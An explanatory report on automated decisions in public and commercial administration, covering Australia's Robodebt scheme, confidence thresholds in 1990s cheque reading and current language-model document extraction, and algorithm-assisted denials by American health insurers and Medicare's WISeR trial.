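The government justified the scheme by arguing that people who had under-reported their earnings should repay public money. Earlier data-matching had found hundreds of thousands of discrepancies, far more than officers could review. The May 2015 budget included a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. DHS planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years and predicted they would save A$1.1 billion gross, or about A$1,270 per review.

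Some recipients had been overpaid. But the Royal Commission points out that a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and that officers had probably already recovered most of the money from those years by choosing the strongest cases. The forecast was calculated as though the remaining files were equally promising. The online system also worked so badly that DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. The scheme never reached its promised savings.

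Officials later defended averaging as the best available evidence, used only when a recipient had not taken the chance to provide something better. This defence has some merit if the recipient ignored a clear question, but none if the letter never arrived. It also leaves out DHS's power to ask the employer, which its officers had previously used.

Officials knew about the legal problem from the beginning. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015, DHS told ministers that DSS had advised that the law would have to change. By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved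 the measure on 25 March.

The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. In 2017, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence. They found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison.

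### How the rule survived its appeals

A recipient could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Several tribunal members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. Human review worked for the people who reached the tribunal because its members had the time, authority and evidence to change the result.

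DHS disagreed with these rulings but did not challenge them at the tribunal's higher level. It looked for other evidence in those cases, as the tribunal had directed, but kept averaging everyone else's income. Because the error was systematic, one successful appeal should have raised doubts about thousands of other debts. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so few outsiders noticed the pattern.

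In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, told DSS in draft advice that the law did not permit averaging as the scheme used it. DSS did not have the advice finalised or act on it. Two recipients then took their cases to the Federal Court. In the first, *Masterton*, DHS recalculated the debt as nil, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady amount over exactly the period the employer had declared.

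When the government settled the second case, *Amato*, in November 2019, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November, shortly before the settlement became formal, the responsible minister announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaged data alone.

### Refunds and two settlements

In May 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. According to the Royal Commission, some 381,000 people received refunds totalling A$746 million. Beach puts the amount recovered from them at about A$751 million. The refunds repaid people for debts they never owed, but did not compensate them for the time they went without the money or for the distress.

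A class action sought that compensation. The parties settled in November 2020, and in June 2021 the court approved payments of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action then tried to appeal against the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

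In September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million more in compensation. Attorney-General Rowland announced the agreement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* and called the scheme "illegal and immoral". Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. With legal and administrative costs, the new settlement may reach A$548.5 million, so the two settlements together may cost about A$660 million, on top of the refunds. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered.

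People who repaid an averaged debt they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss. Others can receive A$1,000 if they show the demand harmed them, and anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

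The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also criticised the scheme as a costly failure when judged by its own financial goals.

### Why a test of the code would have passed

Programmers commonly test software against its specification, a description of what the program should do. A tester using the woman's record would enter A$26,000, expect an averaged income of A$1,000 a fortnight and a debt of A$5,850, and get both figures. The program would pass this test and others like it because the mistake is in the specification.

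Robodebt also had ordinary bugs. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and when it failed to match an employer's name in the two records, it could count the same earnings twice. Tests against the specification can catch such faults, but DHS missed some of them because it launched the full system without properly evaluating its pilot or trying out the screens on recipients. A system with no bugs would still have sent the woman her demand.

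Finding the fault in the rule required comparing its results with people's actual earnings in each fortnight. DHS officers had been reviewing about 20,000 files a year, often with detailed pay records, so the department could have run the new rule on a sample of closed cases to see how often it produced a debt where an officer had found none.

The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation shows that even a check of the rules themselves can miss such a fault. He examined the system's business rules, the written conditions that the software applied, and reported that they raised accurate debts on the available information. The A$5,850 in the example is accurate in this sense, because the software has only an annual total to work from. He also concluded that the rules correctly reflected the law, but DSS had given him a misleading account of its legal advice. Ministers later cited his report as proof that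 the scheme was sound.

The rule treated a year's earnings as if they had arrived in equal instalments, an error that was easy to see for anyone who considered how people actually work. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, explained the problem to the minister in December 2016. Whiteford raised it in 2017 and recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he thought "they can't possibly have done that". Recipients found the error much harder to see because their debt notices did not explain the calculation.

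Because one rule had produced all the averaged debts, the government could also trace and cancel them together. When a language model misreads documents, there may be no single faulty instruction to find.

### Australian law since the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. People affected by an automated decision would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language where they used automation, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

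Australia already had many separate provisions authorising automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Use of automated decision making by government*, counted 46 instances of primary legislation containing them. Some include safeguards, while others only give permission. The consultation closed in January 2025, and the department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarised the responses that August. In July 2026 the government was still at the stage of asking the Attorney-General to lead the development of a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

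Officials who prepare new laws have firmer instructions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) requires express legislative authority for any system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation, and warns that automation can produce many inaccurate decisions in a short time. This requirement could have brought Robodebt before Parliament, but authorising software to make the decisions would not have made averaging lawful, because averaging conflicted with the Social Security Act whether a person or software applied it.

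Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to create a mandatory framework. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would carry out both of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation and require transparency, human oversight and review. In early November the House of Representatives was still considering the bill, and the government had given no date for a draft of its own framework, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news agency report.

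Publishing the rules would help, but critics had identified the averaging error by early 2017 and the scheme still ran for almost three more years. An auditor would need the power to stop a system, or at least to force a department to answer, but the Royal Commission's proposal mentions only monitoring and auditing.

The news agency also describes a current example from *Computer Says No*, a report by the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body. The government uses a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool to set the level of home care older people receive. The Centre reports that the tool regularly underestimates their needs and that assessors are not allowed to correct the result.

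## Cheque readers: learned reading with a threshold for human checking

In the 1990s, researchers at AT&T built a system that learned to read printed and handwritten amounts on bank cheques. It estimated how likely each reading was to be right and passed the doubtful ones to a person, whereas Robodebt treated every annual total as equally good evidence. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) explains how the cheque reader worked.

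A cheque states the amount twice, in numerals and in words, and the system read only the numerals. A script like O2's could not have done this because it needs the right value in a known field. Printed business cheques have clear digits but no standard layout, and the date, the cheque number or a "not to exceed" limit can look like the amount. On personal cheques the amount is usually in a standard place, but the handwriting may be hard to read.

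### From ink to an amount

The software first looks for rectangular areas that might contain the amount. It gives each area a penalty based on features such as position and size, with lower penalties for likelier areas. It keeps several candidates because it often cannot identify the right one without reading them.

It then cuts each area into pieces of ink. A piece may be a whole character or part of one, so the software tries every way of grouping neighbouring pieces into characters.

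Next, the software runs each possible character through LeNet-5, a neural network, which is a program with many numerical settings that training adjusts to fit examples. The network gives a penalty to each of 95 printable characters and to a "rubbish" class for shapes that are not characters. The software discards any reading that could not be an amount, adds up the penalties for each remaining one and chooses the one with the lowest total.

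To get a confidence score, it compares the best reading with all the possible readings. If E is a reading's total penalty, the score is:

confidence = e^(−E of the best reading) ÷ sum of e^(−E) over all readings

Suppose the software could read the amount on a cheque as $47.00, $41.00 or $4,700, with penalties of 1, 4 and 6. The score for $47.00 is 0.368 ÷ (0.368 + 0.018 + 0.002), or about 95 per cent. On a more clearly written cheque, the penalties for the other two readings might be 6 and 8, and the score would be over 99 per cent. If the score is below a set threshold, the software rejects the cheque and a person reads it.

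The score covers only the readings the software evaluated. If the software missed the area with the amount, it could give a high score to another clearly printed number.

The developers trained the network on 500,000 images of characters and then on characters cut from real cheques. They could also train the whole system on images of complete cheques labelled with the correct amount, so nobody had to mark where each digit began. In the version they tested on business cheques, this whole-system training adjusted only a few settings and made little difference.

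### What the banks accepted

According to LeCun and colleagues, automatic reading became worthwhile for a bank when the machine could read 50 per cent of cheques with less than 1 per cent error, leaving the rest to people. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio report in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* that, on a representative mixture of business and personal cheques, the system read 50 per cent correctly, rejected 49 per cent and got 1 per cent wrong. That 1 per cent is a share of all cheques, so about 2 per cent of the cheques the machine accepted (51 in every 100) were wrong.

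So the system failed to read half the cheques, but it was still useful because a person dealt with nearly all of its failures. It did better on 646 printed business cheques, reading 82 per cent correctly, rejecting 17 per cent and getting 1 per cent wrong. The previous system also got 1 per cent of these cheques wrong but rejected 31 per cent, so the new system reduced the work left for people but not the error rate.

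NCR, which makes equipment for banks, built the system into its cheque-reading machines, and several American banks used it from June 1996. The scale is uncertain because the 1998 paper mentions millions of cheques a month in one place and millions a day in others.

A learned model reads the cheque and gives the reading a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, a fixed if-then rule sends the cheque to a person for checking. At O2, somebody had to foresee each reason for passing a case to a clerk, but the cheque reader needs only this one rule for smudges, odd sevens and touching zeros, provided that the score falls whenever one of them makes an error more likely.

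### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what errors and checks cost. Let p be the probability that a reading is wrong, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a check. Accepting the reading costs p × L on average. Checking it costs c, assuming a check always finds any error. The bank should therefore check when p × L is greater than c, which makes the threshold for p equal to c ÷ L.

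If a clerk's check costs $2 and an error costs $100, the threshold is a 2 ÷ 100, or 2 per cent, chance of error. The machine should keep a cheque if it is at least 98 per cent confident in its reading and pass it to a clerk otherwise. The table applies these costs to 1,000 invented cheques.

| Probability of error | Cheques | Expected errors | Cost if accepted | Cost if checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
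| 0.2% | 500 | 1 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | $200 | $400 |
| 4% | 150 | 6 | $600 | $300 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | $1,000 | $200 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | $2,000 | $100 |

Accepting everything would cost $3,900 and checking everything $2,000. With a threshold of 2 per cent, the machine accepts the first 700 cheques and clerks check the other 300, for a total cost of $900. Raising the threshold to 5 per cent moves 150 cheques from the clerks to the machine, which saves $300 in checking but lets through six more errors, costing $600. Lowering it from 2 to 0.5 per cent sends another 200 cheques to the clerks, which costs $400 and prevents $200 of losses.

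The threshold applies to each cheque, so the accepted cheques as a group have a lower error rate than the threshold allows. In the example, the machine accepts 700 cheques and makes three errors, or about 0.4 per cent. The real system's accepted cheques had an average error rate of about 2 per cent, so the least certain of them must have had a higher risk of error. If a bank had chosen that threshold by this formula, an error must have cost it less than about fifty times as much as a human check.

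Using a single value for L is a simplification. Reading $47 as $41 causes a small loss, but reading it as $4,700 could cause a large one. If a human check costs $2, an error that costs $20 justifies a threshold of 10 per cent, and an error that costs $10,000 justifies a threshold of 0.02 per cent. A bank could therefore check large amounts more often than small ones.

The assumption that a check always finds the error is also too generous, because reviewers miss some errors. If clerks find only 80 per cent of errors, a check prevents an average loss of 0.8 × p × L, and the threshold in the example rises to 2.5 per cent. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), even experienced lawyers were less accurate than language models at deciding which legal invoices to dispute.

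### Calibration

The formula needs the real probability of an error, but the software supplies only a score. A system is calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that about 98 per cent of answers with a score of 98 per cent are correct.

Suppose an overconfident reader gives each of 1,000 cheques a score of 99 per cent, but only 950 of the readings are right. The rule is based on a 1 per cent chance of error, so it accepts them all, with an expected loss of $1,000. The actual loss is 50 × $100, or $5,000. Checking all 1,000 cheques would have cost $2,000.

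The usual measure of this fault is the expected calibration error. A tester sorts the answers into groups by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

calibration error = sum of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average score|

If the same reader gives another 1,000 cheques a score of 80 per cent and 780 are right, the gaps are 4 and 2 percentage points and the calibration error is their average, 3 points, or 0.03. A low average can hide groups with large gaps. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends separate figures for each category of document and for fields where errors matter more. It also requires confidence to be measured for the unit the office will act on. If ten fields are each 99 per cent likely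 to be right and their errors are independent, the whole document has only a 90 per cent chance of being right.

An office can often correct overconfidence. If a sample of checked cheques shows that readings scored at 99 per cent are right only 95 per cent of the time, the software can replace 99 with 95, and the rule will then send these cheques to a clerk. But the scores also have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system that gives every field a score of 74 per cent, and gets 74 per cent of them right, is perfectly calibrated but useless for this purpose, because any threshold would accept all the fields or none.

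### How well current models read

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. An office can give it a scanned page and a prompt listing the fields it wants, without building special software to find, separate and read the characters. Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) compared eleven systems at the insurer John Hancock on 750 computer-generated cheques. Each system had to return the payee, amount, date and bank. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and spurious values.

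| Reader | Cheques with all four fields right | F1 for amount | F1 for date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules applied to scanned text | 0% | 0.721 | 0.162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8% | 0.874 | 0.468 |
| GPT-5 | 41.7% | 0.970 | 0.772 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.4% | 0.963 | 0.791 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on 2,998 similar cheques | 88.9% | 0.992 | 0.960 |

The general models read amounts well, but errors on dates lowered their overall scores the most. Claude tended to return every string that looked like a date, including 686 wrong ones. Five changes to GPT-4.1's prompt and image settings raised its accuracy on dates only from about 79 to 81 per cent. Stronger general models have come out since and may do better.

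Qwen, a much smaller model that a company can run on its own computers, did best because it had been trained on this kind of cheque. Such training can also produce systematic errors. When Patel and colleagues tested a smaller trained version on 400 Indian cheques, it returned the date 06/05/2024 for every one, and all its training cheques had been from 2024.

On insurance application forms with 36 fields, the two Qwen models read 92.7 per cent of the fields correctly after training on such forms, compared with 76.8 per cent for GPT-4.1 without that training. Almost all of the difference came from tick-boxes. At 92.7 per cent accuracy, an average form still has between two and three wrong fields.

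Length causes different errors. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, tested 14 systems on 370 business documents, including invoices, tax forms and legal filings. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9 per cent on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9 per cent on those of more than fifty. General models often read the values on a page correctly but stopped before the end of a long list. Other common errors were choosing the wrong one of several similar dates or amounts and inventing a value for a blank box. (Contracts invite the same confusion between amounts, and in the US contract cuts discussed later, a language model misread contract values.)

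A specialised product, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, scored 94.4 per cent on the long documents, which suggests that better software around a model can largely solve the problem of length. However, the company that sells LlamaExtract also created the test.

### Whether their confidence scores can drive the rule

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one in the prompt. An office can also use the probabilities that the model assigns to each fragment of text it generates, or run the same prompt several times and count how often the answers agree.

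Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested all three methods with GPT-4o on invoices, where the model got about 73 per cent of the fields right. The test measured how often a correct answer had a higher score than a wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scoring would get 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect method would get 1. The three methods got between 0.69 and 0.74, and at a threshold of 50 per cent they accepted almost every answer.

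Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, found similar results at the Singaporean bank OCBC with two newer models on invoices and advertising order forms. Repeating the prompt five times was no more reliable than asking once for a score. Repetition exposes errors that vary from run to run, but many of the models' errors were systematic.

In a test at the American bank BNY, described in *CARLAR Influence*, Choi, Paul and Singh (2026) had GPT-4.1 read 243 cheques. They accepted a reading of the numerals if its confidence was at least 90 per cent. The confidence came from GPT-4.1 in one run and, in another, from optical character recognition (OCR), software that only transcribes the characters on a page. The table shows the results, converted into shares of all cheques, beside those of the 1990s system.

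| Reader | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s system, mixed cheques | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1, own confidence | 54% | 31% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1, OCR confidence | 57% | 1% | 42% |

GPT-4.1 was slightly less accurate on the cheques it kept using its own confidence (63.5 per cent) than on all the cheques (67.9 per cent), so this filter was worse than picking cheques at random. Filtering by OCR confidence raised accuracy from 92.2 to 98.6 per cent. The results do not allow a fair comparison between the readers, because the two runs started from different accuracies and the 243 cheques were unusual. On about half of them the numerals and words showed different amounts, and the rest had no label for one of the two. Comparing accuracy before and after filtering within each run is more informative, and it clearly favours OCR confidence.

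A bank could add a second rule that sends a cheque to a person if the amounts in words and numerals differ, which can be a sign of a reading error or fraud. This rule would miss any cheque for which the model wrongly reported equal amounts. GPT-4.1 did this for 9.7 per cent of the 124 cheques whose amounts were known to differ, and for 71 per cent when Choi and colleagues blacked out the numerals and left the words visible. The model may have filled in one amount from the other, although equal answers do not prove it.

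More promising methods use evidence from outside the model's answer. Jin and colleagues check whether the print is legible and agrees with the OCR text, whether the value is where that field usually appears on similar documents, and whether it passes tests such as net plus tax equalling the total. They also compare the answer with a second model's. A separate program, trained on documents with known answers, combines this evidence into one score. In one case, Gemini gave the print date at the foot of a page as the date of issue, with a confidence of 99.5 per cent. The combined score was 8.3 per cent, because dates of issue rarely appear there. The 1990s reader also used position as evidence.

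If the office tolerates errors in up to 10 per cent of accepted fields, it can accept at most 7 per cent of all fields using the models' own scores, and between 49 and 72 per cent using the combined score. This is a large improvement, but 10 per cent is a loose target. If each check costs $2, accepting fields at that error rate is cheaper than checking them only if a wrong field costs less than $20. At a target of 5 per cent, the office could accept only 28 per cent of the fields on real invoices using the combined score. The threshold also depends on the sample used to set it, and may fail if new documents are very different from that sample.

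Kumar combined similar evidence and raised his measure from at most 0.74 to 0.93. Adjusting the scores afterwards cut the calibration error from 0.199 to 0.034. But he claims 99.1 per cent accuracy for the 80 per cent of fields with the highest scores, which is impossible because it would require about 79 correct fields in every 100, and GPT-4o got only 73 right. At most 92 per cent of that group could have been correct, so the 99.1 per cent figure may belong to a smaller group. His test covered only 267 fields.

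A confidence threshold cannot catch a value that the model never returned. If a model stops halfway through a list of payments, every row it did return may be correct and rightly get a high score. To detect the missing rows, the office needs another check, such as comparing the sum of the rows with the total printed on the document.

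## Health insurers: algorithms that recommend and doctors who sign

American health insurers rely on doctors to correct software's mistakes, much as the rule for checking cheques depended on clerks usually correcting doubtful readings. When software finds a reason not to pay for a treatment, a doctor or another clinician usually has to approve the refusal, and insurers point to that approval when critics accuse them of letting a computer decide. The amount of work clinicians do before signing varies a great deal.

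### Cigna's PxDx: a list and a batch of signatures

Cigna, one of the largest insurers in the United States, uses a rule-based system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check claims for tests that patients have already had. Each claim has one code for the test and another for the diagnosis, and the software checks the pair against a list of the tests Cigna accepts for each illness. If the pair is not on the list, the software marks the claim for denial as "not medically necessary" and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

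The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told them. According to internal records, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period.

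Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said Cigna wanted it because an ordinary denial passed through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, which made it cheaper to pay small bills without reviewing them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the saving depended on doctors not doing one, much as Robodebt's savings depended on recipients not telephoning.

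Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would normally require a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

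Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system doesn't deny anyone care because the review comes after treatment. It also called the claim that its doctors reject cases without examining them "incorrect", but declined to explain how they examine them. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members have sued in California, alleging that Cigna broke the state's requirement of a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. The 1.2-second figure comes from journalists who saw company documents, not from a court.

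### nH Predict: a forecast of the discharge date

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Many people receive it through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to provide the cover. UnitedHealth is one of these insurers. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed the algorithm nH Predict to forecast how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home.

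According to a 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT, the tool uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar patients in a large database, then produces an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. A medical director formally decides when to stop paying. A forecast like this can be accurate on average and still be wrong for an individual patient. If it gives the median stay of similar patients, half of them will need longer.

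The dispute is over how closely staff had to follow the algorithm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a STAT report that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, or about five hours on a 20-day stay. If managers applied that goal to individual patients, doctors would have had almost no room to disagree with the projection.

The families of two deceased members sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool to override the judgement of patients' own doctors. They also allege that the tool has an error rate above 90 per cent, based on the share of denials reversed on appeal, and that only about 0.2 per cent of members appeal. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, says the tool does not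 make coverage decisions. According to the spokesperson, it is a guide to the help a patient may need, and staff decide coverage using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with members and its duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over all or some of the documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested, as Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports. The court then moved the deadlines for evidence and for requesting class-action status. By August the two sides were arguing over a late defence by UnitedHealth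 against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the families' lawyers in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

### WISeR: companies that share the savings

Prior authorisation means a doctor must ask the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. Original Medicare, the part the government runs itself, rarely required this. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year trial in six states. It covers services such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. CMS had reason to review skin substitutes, since average Medicare spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to figures from the health research organisation KFF quoted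 in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

The doctor sends the treatment and diagnosis codes, visit notes, test results and history of earlier treatment to one of six technology companies. The company uses AI to help compare these records with Medicare's existing coverage rules, then approves or refuses the request. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that most decisions will come within three days and that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Software may approve a request without a clinician's review. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a reviewer.

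Doctors can also treat the patient without submitting the request, but then the same company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The regional contractor that handles the money approves or denies the claim according to the company's decision (Senate record on congress.wiki, 2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*).

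CMS pays each company a share of the spending its refusals prevent. A company loses the payment if the doctor successfully resubmits the request within 120 days or if an appeal succeeds, according to National Law Review. CMS also audits decisions and can expel a company that makes too many mistakes. But low quality scores reduce the payment rate by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. If a company's share for a $1,000 procedure it refused were $200, the largest cut would leave it $180.

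The same records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. By comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of prior-authorisation requests in 2025, according to a KFF analysis summarised in Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*. CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so a higher rate is not surprising in itself. But in March CMS wrote to Virtix that complaints from doctors described "denial patterns that raise questions".

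Many early problems had little to do with medical judgement. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter in February, some for up to 23 days. The company blamed a rushed start and said it had fixed most of the causes. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Hanson notes that CMS's warning letters do not establish whether any patient lost necessary care. However, hospitals in Washington State said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

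Outsiders still know little about what the AI does. Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says it never uses its technology to deny care, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a publication critical of the programme. An anonymous engineer told Think Global Health that AI plays little or no part in the decisions and that CMS employees make the final ones. This unconfirmed claim is hard to reconcile with CMS's own description.

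The best evidence of WISeR's effect comes from Neprash and Barnett, two health-policy researchers who compared the six states with the rest of the country. *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that in the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to other states and the remaining services by 19.5 per cent. *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* (Money Talks News) reports that the gap for injections narrowed from about 21 per cent in the first quarter to 9 per cent in the second, while the gap for the other services hardly changed. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no real drop, so the approval requirement is the most likely cause. Neprash says they cannot tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The fall also does not measure the quality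 of AI decisions, because delays and paperwork can deter doctors from requesting approval at all.

In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but that bill stalled. In mid-November 2026 WISeR was still running under a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December.

| | PxDx | nH Predict | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
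| Inputs | Codes for test and diagnosis | Diagnosis, age, living situation, physical function | Codes, clinical notes, test results, earlier treatment |
| Output | Mismatch, marked for denial | Expected stay and discharge date | Approval or proposed refusal |
| Who signs a refusal | Cigna medical director | UnitedHealth medical director | Clinician at the technology company |
| Time per case | 1.2 seconds on average | No established figure | Three days for an answer; no figure for the clinician's own time |
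| Appeals and reversals | Cigna expected 5% to appeal | Alleged: 0.2% appeal, over 90% of those succeed | No overall reversal rate published |
| Reply | Built to speed up payment | A guide that does not decide coverage | A clinician reviews every refusal |

### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

The families suing UnitedHealth treat the share of appeals that succeed as the tool's error rate. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House committee investigating Cigna, drew a similar but more cautious inference. According to ProPublica, she cited Cigna's prior-authorisation appeals, about 80 per cent of which succeeded. If appeals against PxDx denials succeeded at a similar rate, she wrote, members were paying for care that their insurance should have covered.

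People who appeal are more likely than those who don't to have a strong case, a large bill or a doctor willing to write letters, so the share of appeals that succeed can differ from the share of all denials that are wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 200 are wrong. Forty people who were wrongly denied appeal and win, and ten who were correctly denied appeal and lose. The insurer reverses 80 per cent of the denials that are appealed, although only 20 per cent of all its denials were wrong.

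The true error rate could also be higher. If 50 of 1,000 denials are appealed and 40 are reversed, the other 950 remain untested. The error rate could then be anywhere from 4 per cent, if all 950 were correct, to 99 per cent, if all were wrong. At the appeal and reversal rates alleged for nH Predict, the range is from about 0.2 per cent to almost 100.

A reversal may not prove that the original decision was a mistake, because the doctor may have supplied a missing document afterwards. Nor does an unsuccessful appeal prove that the denial was correct, as van Terheyden's first one shows. WISeR also distorts the appeal figures by leaving out patients who go without treatment after a refusal. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused the claim.

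An insurer could estimate how many of its denials are wrong by having independent doctors examine a random sample of them with the full medical records. The sample would have to include people who never complained. If the doctors judged 80 out of 400 denials to be wrong, the estimate would be 20 per cent, give or take about 4 points.

### State laws that require a doctor

Several states have responded by requiring a human decision. A California law in force since January 2025 lets insurers use AI to review claims, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may issue a denial based on medical necessity, and they must consider the patient's own history. A 2025 Texas law bars companies that review treatment for insurers from letting an automated system make such a denial, wholly or partly. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial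 individually and exercise independent judgement.

These laws would apply to a system like PxDx in an ordinary commercial plan. They mostly do not apply to nH Predict or WISeR, because federal rules govern Medicare and largely displace state insurance law for Medicare Advantage. CMS has its own rule for Medicare Advantage plans, and in February 2024 it told insurers that they may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end a patient's care on the prediction alone.

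The laws differ in a way that matters. Cigna's denials already carried a doctor's signature, so a requirement for a doctor to make the decision would change little if batch signing counted. Arizona's demand for an individual review is harder to meet in 1.2 seconds. (European courts have faced a similar question about when human involvement is real.)

### Why a qualified reviewer may still miss errors

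The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask the person to watch the machine for mistakes. But even a motivated operator cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

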